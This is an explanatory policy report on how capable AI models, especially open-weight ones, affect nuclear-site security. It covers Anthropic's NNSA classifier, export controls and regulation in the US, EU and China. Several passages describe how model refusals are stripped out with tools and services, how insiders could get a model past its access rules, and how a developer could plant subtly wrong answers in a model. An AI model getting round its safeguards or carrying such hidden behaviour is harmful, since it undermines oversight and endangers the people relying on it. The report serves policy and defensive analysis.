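Better planning triples the risk at both sites, but the increase is only 2 in 10,000 because getting past the barriers remains very unlikely. When secrets become known, the risk at site B rises to 15 times its original level, while the risk at site A does not rise. The two sites were equally safe before the model existed, so a security review that looked only at the overall risk would not have found this difference.

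Even a small increase in an attack's chance of success can be worth preventing when success would be catastrophic. If a release of radiation would do $100 billion of damage, an extra 2 chances in 10,000 add $20 million to the expected cost of each attempt, and the larger increase at site B adds $140 million.

The expected number of successes also depends on how many groups try. If easier planning led ten groups to try instead of one, that number would rise another tenfold, even at site A. Some groups might also give up after learning from the model how good the barriers are.

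Outsiders can't put real numbers into this calculation, because countries and operators, for good reason, keep their assessments of weaknesses secret. AI developers also lack realistic information about threats and weaknesses, and the Frontier Model Forum says that without it they can hardly design a useful test or decide how much help from a model is too much. But the operator of a site like B can find out which of its protections would fail if an attacker knew about them.

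## Nuclear security when developers' guardrails cannot be relied on

The developer of a closed model can watch for users who seek help with nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a nuclear classifier, a separate program that labels conversations with its Claude models as concerning or harmless. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is meant to find people who want help developing nuclear weapons without hindering those who ask about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

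### Testing a classifier without exposing secrets

A company can't easily write such a program alone, because the people who know which questions are most dangerous work with classified information. NNSA staff began testing Claude in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level Anthropic's staff could access. Anthropic built the classifier from that list.

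Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations, so it used NNSA's example prompts to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the 300 test conversations were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still flag none of 80 about 45% of the time.

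A 1% error rate would matter because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a chatbot has an innocent reason. If 1 in 1,000 such conversations were concerning, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every real case it caught. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, events in the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and some of their conversations were wrongly flagged. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic's account includes no error rate for real conversations.

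Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project security theatre. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* summarises her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. However, some dangerous nuclear information is not secret. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The US government then classified his work. Khlaaf's criticism is still a useful caution about the 94.8% figure, which measures how well the classifier recognises a subject, not whether Claude's answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

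A bigger limitation for nuclear sites is that the classifier screens for weapons development. The experts at the Vienna workshops worried most about sabotage and theft of nuclear material, and someone planning either might never mention a weapon.

The partnership also depends on politics, because a safeguard that needs a government's secrets can lapse if the company and the government fall out. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. By March the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Some cooperation continued, with US intelligence agencies testing Anthropic's Mythos model on their own systems that spring.

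The classifier does not protect a downloaded model, because it runs on Anthropic's servers and a person with a private copy of Kimi K3 sends no conversations to anyone. If Moonshot AI published a similar classifier with its weights, an attacker could turn it off or study it to learn what triggers it. A company that hosts Kimi K3 for customers could still run one, and Anthropic has offered to share its approach with other developers.

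### Why the work falls to the nuclear sector

Lackner and Kara want AI developers and the nuclear sector to share responsibility, but conclude that it will fall "disproportionately" on the sector. They ask developers, for example, to prevent a model from reconstructing a site's layout or identifying weaknesses an attacker could exploit. But nuclear sites differ greatly and keep their security measures secret, so no developer can anticipate every way a model could be misused against them.

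Regulators may be able to agree on some safeguards with the developer of a closed model, but an attacker can easily disable the same safeguards in an open-weight model. Lackner and Kara also expect some developers to leave out adequate guardrails, whether through haste, ignorance or malice.

The experiments on removing refusals support the premise that developers' guardrails cannot be relied on. If nine developers protect their models well and a tenth publishes an equally capable model whose refusals can be removed in an afternoon, a nuclear site's operator faces nearly the same threat as if none had, because attackers can choose the tenth.

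Lackner and Kara make a good case that the nuclear sector will have to do most of the work, but their argument doesn't show that developers have little responsibility or establish who should pay for the work. One release can affect every nuclear site in the world, and each operator can improve security only at its own site. Only a developer can delay a release until operators have had time to prepare.

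### Dangerous knowledge that looks like ordinary engineering

The Frontier Model Forum describes a further difficulty, which also affects closed models. In biology or chemistry, a developer can identify some knowledge that is harmful in itself. This is much harder in nuclear security, because overcoming a site's protection mostly means defeating alarms, locks, computer networks and people. Hospitals, airports and banks rely on these too, and thousands of engineers ask about them for ordinary reasons.

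Developers would struggle to decide what to remove from the training data to filter out this knowledge. They might be able to exclude nuclear weapon designs, but excluding everything about industrial equipment, including manuals for pumps and cameras, would make the model useless to industry. Filtering would also fail if the attacker supplied the site's public records in a prompt, since the model would need only general skill at reading and reasoning. Classifiers on closed models are also limited by the difficulty of telling harmful questions from legitimate ones, because a question about how a camera system works could come from the person installing it.

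Testing whether a model could help an attacker is also difficult, because the tester has to know what a useful answer would look like, and that usually means knowing a real site's weaknesses. The Forum points out that AI developers lack this information because governments and operators classify or restrict it. American law may also complicate testing models on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act can make information about these weapons secret even when someone has worked it out from public sources, so a company might break the law by sharing what its own model produced.

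NNSA partly solved this problem for weapons by turning classified knowledge into warning signs it could share. A nuclear regulator might do something similar for sites. To avoid exposing anyone's secrets, it could invent a facility, write a realistic set of public documents about it, and test whether a model can work out facts that none of the documents contains. A high score would be a clear warning, though a low one would not prove that real sites are safe. The Forum lists testing methods that avoid classified information among its aims for future work.

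Few people know both AI and nuclear security well, so Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings at which AI developers and nuclear regulators can speak without attribution. The Forum also suggests that testing site protection may be more useful than testing models' abilities, because the attacker's main obstacle is access to material. This is sensible advice for a site operator, but it is less satisfactory for AI developers, who without testing their models would have no way of knowing whether their next release makes an attack easier.

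### Five changes for states and operators

Lackner and Kara propose five starting points for national regulators and operators. They warn against treating these as a fixed checklist, since models change quickly and countries differ in what they need and can afford.

Lackner and Kara would give data management a higher priority. Operators now need to judge documents by what a model could infer from the whole collection, including blacked-out words it may be able to guess. They add that records from other sites matter too, because if two plants share a design, documents about one can reveal a good deal about the other. An operator that controls its own documents perfectly may still be exposed by documents a foreign company handled carelessly ten years ago, so regulators would have to coordinate across sites and borders.

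Lackner and Kara also want operators to analyse safety and security together. Safety staff try to prevent accidents and security staff try to stop attackers, and both can miss a common cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. Suppose a machine and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a shared fault also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, that rises to about 11 in 10,000. An accident analyst might accept that risk because the shared fault is rare, but an attacker who learned of the fault would try to cause it deliberately. Lackner and Kara think models may be good at finding such faults.

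Cyber defences would have to assume that attackers have a model that can write code and work increasingly on its own. This matters most for sites that have relied on skilled attackers being scarce. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes an official saying that Mythos found flaws in highly secure systems within hours, though not necessarily that it could exploit them as quickly. Mythos is closed, but open-weight models have trailed closed ones in cyber ability by only months.

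Isolating control systems should still help. In 2019 attackers got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam plant, but isolation kept them out of the systems that run the reactors, according to NDTV's *Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It*. An administrative network may hold documents that would help someone plan a later attack, so operators should protect it too. NDTV also warns that small modular reactors, a newer and more automated type, may be more vulnerable.

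The supply chain needs similar attention because an attacker who can't enter a site may be able to reach one of its suppliers. A model could help the attacker identify the companies that provide an important component, find one with weak security, or pose as a trusted supplier. Operators would have to confirm a supplier's identity through a separate channel and inspect what arrives, even when the paperwork is flawless. Contracts would also need to cover the supplier's own records, since an operator gains little by withholding details that its supplier publishes.

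Finally, staff need better preparation for social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people to get information or access. Employees who learned to spot phishing by its clumsy language may not recognise a fluent message that mentions their real projects. Lackner and Kara recommend software that detects phishing and training on how AI chatbots can be used to recruit insiders. This may be the most valuable of the five changes, because insiders played a part in nearly every well-documented theft or sabotage.

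Most of these measures are familiar, and nobody has tested how much they would reduce the risk from AI. But they work regardless of which model an attacker uses or who removed its guardrails. They would also help against attackers who use no AI, so a country that overestimated the threat from models would not have wasted its money.

### Whether to publish less

Better data management conflicts with the nuclear sector's long practice of telling the public how its sites work. Lackner and Kara say that countries may need to discuss how much information to release. Residents and independent scientists use the documents the sector publishes to question whether a plant is safe. If regulators withheld everything that might be useful to a model, these outsiders would be less able to find faults that could cause an accident.

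A regulator can reduce the conflict by asking how each detail helps the public. People who live near a plant need to know how much radiation it releases and what to do in an emergency. They rarely need exact drawings or equipment model numbers. The regulator could publish a shorter version and let an independent reviewer see the full one.

Withholding documents should also do more to protect new sites than old ones, whose documents have already spread. A planned reactor has a much smaller public record, so its regulator can still decide what to release. If a company intends to build many reactors to one design, this decision matters most for the first reactor, because its documents will also describe the others.

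AI also gives institutions a reason to make documents easier to find. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA* reported that the IAEA signed an agreement in December 2025 with Atomic Canyon, an American company, to make the agency's unclassified information more accessible through AI. This could save regulators and engineers much of the time they waste looking for old records, but a tool that helps an engineer find everything about a component can help anyone else who can use it. The company or agency that runs the tool can keep logs and restrict accounts, but it can't control how someone who downloads the records searches them with an open-weight model.

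Official action in 2026 mostly concerned AI inside nuclear sites and cyberattacks on those sites. At the IAEA's computer security conference in May, regulators discussed how to check AI systems whose reasoning they can't follow, according to VCDNP. An IAEA research project on the security of AI used in nuclear technology will develop ways to find weaknesses in these systems and train people to manage them, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that Britain's National Risk Register for 2026 names AI-enhanced cyberattacks and insiders as threats to civil nuclear plants.

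These steps may improve cyber defence, but they don't tell an operator what to publish. The IAEA's draft guide on sensitive information comes closer because it warns about combining records that are harmless on their own, though each country decides how to protect its sites. Delay is a common problem in this field. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, observe that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond.

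### Open-weight models inside the nuclear industry

Privacy is a strong reason for nuclear operators to use open-weight models themselves. Operators hold huge collections of technical documents, many too sensitive to send to an outside company. Staff could search and summarise these documents with a model running on the operator's own isolated machines. An operator can also test one version of a model thoroughly and keep using it.

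In Power Magazine's *DeepSeek Launch Should Prompt AI Security Reviews Across the Nuclear Industry*, published soon after DeepSeek released R1, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, urged plant operators to tell employees not to use R1 for work or share company data with it. He acknowledged that operators could host a version internally, but wanted a rigorous review first. His company sells AI tools to the nuclear industry, so he had a commercial interest in warning customers off a free alternative.

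One of his concerns was that the model could learn sensitive information. That is a good reason to keep staff off DeepSeek's own website. The concern applies much less to a private copy, because using a model doesn't change its weights. The information would enter the weights only if the operator trained the model on it, and the operator would then have to guard that copy as closely as the documents.

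Doubts about a model's origin are harder to dismiss. A developer could in principle train a model to give subtly wrong answers in particular circumstances, and the operator could not rule this out by inspecting the weights. Running the model locally keeps the operator's data in-house but doesn't make the answers trustworthy. Choosing an American release doesn't remove the doubt either, since many are adaptations of Chinese models. According to VCDNP, speakers at the Vienna panel in December 2025 wanted developers to make AI systems traceable and reproducible. Most open-weight models fall short because their developers keep the training data secret.

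Weak guardrails can also create risks inside a nuclear site. If employees can get a model to bypass its rules, it may show restricted records to someone who has no right to see them. An insider could exploit this to reach any record the model can open. Operators therefore can't rely on the model to withhold records from its users, and need ordinary access controls to limit which documents it can open for each person.

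How much this matters depends on the task. An engineer who asks a model to find a maintenance record can check the answer against the original, but there would be much less time to catch a mistake if the model controlled equipment. At the May conference, Mara Zarka of VCDNP recommended that operators weigh the costs and benefits of each use, including the physical and computer security risks. The defensive uses she listed included analysing network traffic and detecting malicious software.

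Open-weight models may be especially useful for finding out how much a nuclear operator's public records reveal. The operator's security staff could give a model those records and see what it infers, much as an attacker would. A closed model might refuse, as closed models did when Hugging Face investigated its own break-in, and the operator would not want to send the results to another company. A private copy of an open-weight model, even one without refusals, would work better. The operator would need to protect the findings, because a list of a site's weaknesses is more dangerous than the records it came from.

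### What remains between a user and harm

Once a model's guardrails are gone, the danger depends on what else a person needs to cause harm. This differs considerably between fields.

| Field | What an attacker still needs | Main weakness of the remaining defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear theft or sabotage | Guarded material, or access to protected equipment | Insiders, and secrets that public records may reveal |
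| Biology | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials | Vaccines and treatments can take years |
| Ordinary computer systems | A system within reach that has an unrepaired flaw | Many owners install repairs late |
| Water, power and other infrastructure | Access through a network or in person | Old equipment is hard to update, and protection varies between sites |

Nuclear security has the best physical barriers of the four. A thief still has to steal plutonium, because a model can't produce it. Biological agents can multiply, and much of the equipment for working with them is common in ordinary laboratories, so the main obstacle in biology is skill, which a better model may be able to supply. This is one reason refusals and data filtering matter more in biology, although both are less reliable in an open-weight model than the physical barriers around stored nuclear material.

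Attackers on ordinary computer systems may need nothing physical, and a capable model can do part of the work as well as advise on it. Defenders can repair software quickly, but attackers lose little when an attempt fails. Someone who fails to break into one company's network can try another the same evening, whereas a group that fails at a nuclear site is likely to face armed guards.

Power stations and waterworks resemble nuclear sites in many ways, and the same general knowledge would help someone attack any of them. The speakers in Vienna thought the nuclear sector stood out for how much it publishes and how badly an attack could affect people, property and the environment. A model therefore has more information to draw on about nuclear sites, but those sites also have stricter security. Britain added cyberattacks on water infrastructure to its risk register in 2026 after reports of attacks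 on the water sector.

Physical barriers are reassuring mainly at the most sensitive nuclear sites. Lackner and Kara left out places that hold other highly radioactive material, and the graded approach allows lighter protection where the possible harm is smaller. A group that used a model to study a well-guarded reactor might decide to attack a waterworks instead.

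## Who can control release and distribution

Keeping capable models away from attackers matters more for the security of waterworks and other lightly protected places than for that of reactors. Developers, hosting sites, cloud companies and governments can each make such models harder to get, but they can do little about copies people already have.

### Developers

A developer has almost complete control over a model until it publishes the weights, and almost none afterwards. Before then, it can keep the weights private, delay their release or weaken some of the model's abilities.

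Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that several Chinese developers had used this control that year. Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

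Alibaba can charge for access to a model that nobody can download, so caution may not be its only motive for withholding the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that weakening a model's cyber ability by leaving material about attacks out of its training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. Whatever Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Kimi K3 weights that people downloaded in July are unchanged.

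### Hosting sites

Hugging Face can remove a model from its library and suspend the account that uploaded it. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the company's rules, uploaders must also act to reduce misuse before sharing anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face judges other machine-learning content case by case, even when the content breaks no specific rule, and ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no criteria for these decisions. The company can therefore take down a modified copy at its discretion.

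Stokel-Walker (2026) reported on 11 November that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. His article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, questioned how well the company was following its own policy on uncensored models. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told him that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

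A model advertised for attacks is an easy case because the uploader has stated its purpose. A copy labelled "uncensored" is harder because its users may be mostly novelists and security researchers, so Hugging Face would have to decide whether missing refusals alone justify removing it. The company could base that decision on how capable the model is, and would then need to test only modified copies of the strongest models, a tiny part of its library.

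Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes suggests that clear rules would not be enough without active checks. Its policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after earlier investigations, but most of the users involved appeared to have kept their accounts. The European nonprofit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the applications it audited on the site moderated their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). Because these tools make images, they are evidence of how Hugging Face enforces its rules, not of whether open-weight models help people make weapons.

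Even removing every language model without refusals from Hugging Face would mostly send determined users elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described how Civitai users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and uploaded the banned models to Hugging Face. People who want language models without refusals could do the same. They could also make new ones by downloading the original weights, which Hugging Face would still offer, and removing the refusals with a program such as Heretic.

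Some companies now sell access to modified copies. Abliteration.ai offers a version of GLM-5.3 without its guardrails through a web page or a programming interface, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. One of its founders says the service helps defenders move faster by letting them imitate attackers. Customers can add their own filters, but the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article was published. GLM-5.3 is too large for most people to run at home, so such a service probably helps an unskilled attacker more than another model file on Hugging Face would.

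Removing copies still helps somewhat. A casual user may give up if a quick search no longer finds one, and the police can more easily investigate a person who had to ask for one in a criminal forum.

Nvidia bought Hugging Face in 2026 and has conflicting incentives as the owner of its model library. Nvidia profits from wide use of models, but it also needs the American government's permission to sell chips abroad, so officials may find it easier to influence than an independent company.

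### Cloud companies

Cloud companies that host models have the most influence when few people can run the model themselves, as with Kimi K3. But a customer who loses access can move to another provider, and a state or a well-funded criminal group can buy its own servers.

Pressure on careful providers can therefore worsen security. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI by July 2026, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to keep regulated businesses away from Chinese models. He warned against scaring the largest cloud companies into dropping the models, because start-ups would then go to "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A provider that doesn't keep records or check users' identities would be worse for security than a large company that does.

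Cloud companies also rent out the computing power that developers use for training. A provider that refuses to rent to a developer can delay a model before any weights exist.

### The United States before Kimi K3

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them, because there was not yet enough evidence to justify restrictions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

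The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how much more power the US government has over closed models than over open-weight ones. The Commerce Department imposed the controls with just an unpublished letter to Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

### The response to Kimi K3 and the charge of distillation

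Kimi K3 strengthened the position of officials who wanted restrictions on Chinese models. The Decoder reported that the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the White House had been considering since 2025 whether to put Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issue security warnings, or make American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. In July the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The same article cited a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Dario Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic never sought a ban, which is compatible with lobbying for narrower limits.

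The administration's main accusation was distillation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on companies guilty of it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

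Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

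Both sides could be partly right. Anthropic and OpenAI can see suspicious requests in their own logs, so their evidence of attempts is probably good. But they can't tell from the logs how much of Kimi K3's ability came from their models' answers, and the accusers compete with Moonshot for customers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China went further in a joint report of 20 November and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

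According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic's technical countermeasures were to stop users from editing a conversation's history, which had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning, and to separate older models from newer ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts against distillation would mainly slow intermediate updates, because developers use other models' outputs in the later stages of training. The long initial training run for a new flagship depends more on computing power.

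### American policy in December 2026

By late November the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor punished their developers, according to The Straits Times. The administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. Disclosure might embarrass some companies into switching, but it would also have embarrassed the government, because a federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

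Safety testing remains voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed in June invited developers to submit their most advanced models for government review. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the White House told American companies at a meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was created. American officials can test a Chinese model without its developer's help once the weights are public, but by then the results can only help defenders prepare.

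Congress is considering several proposals. A revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November, would set federal safety standards for powerful models and generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Lawmakers were also trying to add chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

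Any licensing scheme for weights may also face a constitutional challenge. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, but in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech too. He advises Congress to build free-speech protections into any licensing law whether or not they are.

The two House committees want the country to develop a competitive open-weight alternative, find out which Chinese models are in use, share information about threats and penalise distillation. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) supported developing an alternative but found the committees' report vague about how Chinese models endanger the companies that use them. He noted that the companies examined in the report already took precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted.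 An American alternative would make customers less dependent on China, but an attacker could remove its refusals as easily as those of a Chinese model.

The strongest American measure now in force controls computing power. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators who already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late and that the rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all access to overseas computing could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

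That would give defenders more time, but the rule delays harmless models along with dangerous ones and doesn't make any of them safer. Its effect will vary between companies. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. He thought it would become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

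### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare documentation for regulators and for companies that use the models, explaining how the models were built. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

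The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines by their high-impact abilities. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Even if the developer of such a model publishes the weights for free, it must evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would put them over the Act's threshold.

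Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law covers developers anywhere if they put a model on the European market, which can include offering it as a download. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

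In practice the Commission has most power over companies with European staff, customers or assets. Collecting a fine from a Chinese start-up with none of these would be difficult. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can remove the weights only from its own page. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse of open weights, and directs their effort towards safeguards before release and warnings to users.

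Someone who removes a model's refusals will probably have none of these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Other laws may apply to what the person does with the copy, but Europe's rules for general-purpose models mainly govern the company that trained the original model.

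### China

China's older rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. In a more relevant step, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports.

One proposed entry in China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports would ban the export of certain AI technologies that write malicious code, change it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The commerce ministry said such technology could threaten humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained it, according to its answers to journalists reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A similar fear underlies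 American calls for testing.

The draft would require an export licence for the weights of the most advanced models. A model is covered if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranks in the world's top ten by certain measures. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first limit by 20 October, but four models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. A company could avoid the second limit by training a slightly smaller model. The ranking test is harder to avoid but vague, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

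The licence would probably stop few open releases. The ministry promises automatic licences for publishing restricted technology as open source, and says exports could go ahead as soon as a company reports them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the controls also exempt any listed AI technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

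Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or API without a licence, but running it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. Selling access from servers in China would therefore involve the least paperwork. This might encourage companies to keep their best weights private, which would also let them monitor use.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any technology on it. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases by 22 October, within a week of the announcement, according to a state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. So far registration seems to inform the government more than it hinders companies, but it gives officials a process they could tighten later.

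The proposal may already have influenced developers. Ding and Anderson link the weaker cyber abilities of recent Chinese models to the draft ban and other official signals. But Zhipu's review of GLM-5.3 came two months before the draft, so the company must have had other reasons for it. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

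### Does restriction fail if one country acts alone?

Opponents of restriction argue that it is pointless for one country to withhold models while others release them. This is largely correct for American open-weight models at present, because the strongest open weights are Chinese and a ban on American releases would take little away from attackers.

The argument is weaker against measures that several countries adopt. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, so only a few need to cooperate. Suppose each company able to build a dangerous model has an independent 90% chance of holding it back. Two companies would both hold back 81% of the time, but ten would all do so only 35% of the time. Restriction is therefore most feasible soon after a new ability appears, when only the leading companies' models have it.

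China's draft proposal suggests that some agreement is possible on technology for cyberattacks, and perhaps on biology, since the draft would also ban exports of techniques for making germs more dangerous. Agreement on general-purpose models looks much harder, because China wants to encourage open releases and the United States wants to slow Chinese developers whatever they release.

Even a country acting alone can gain time if it controls something that developers elsewhere need. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the clearest example.

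### Does banning lawful use stop criminals?

Amodei and others object that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop attackers. They are right about direct use, since a rule for businesses would be unlikely to stop criminal hackers. According to Ding and Anderson, CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. A ban would also take the models away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 against an intruder.

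A ban might still affect criminals indirectly by reducing what developers earn from lawful customers. This effect would be slow and uncertain, because those customers are all over the world and some developers have state support.

The objection is strong against bans on use but much weaker against rules for hosts, because a criminal without suitable hardware needs somebody else's servers. If every large cloud company had to check customers' identities and watch for attacks, that person would have to find a less scrupulous provider, pay more or settle for a weaker model. Groups with their own servers would not be affected.

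A ban on use keeps lawful firms away from a Chinese model, which directly addresses government fears that the model contains hidden faults or that companies will become dependent on Chinese suppliers. Officials often present these concerns together with misuse by criminals, which makes a single ban look as though it would solve both problems.

### The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

People who want international control of AI sometimes point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Most of its members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the IAEA, and in return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but it depends on physical properties of nuclear material that model weights don't have.

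| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Published weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people get more | Slow production in specialised plants | Copying a file | Purchase from a few manufacturers |
| What a secret transfer leaves behind | Missing material in the owner's accounts | Nothing missing | Missing chips, unless someone rents them remotely |
| How inspectors could detect it | Measuring stocks, sampling dust, watching plants | Rarely possible for a private copy | Checking sales, data centres and electricity use |
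| Whether authorities can take it back | Yes, if they find it | Only by deleting every copy | Yes, if they find them |

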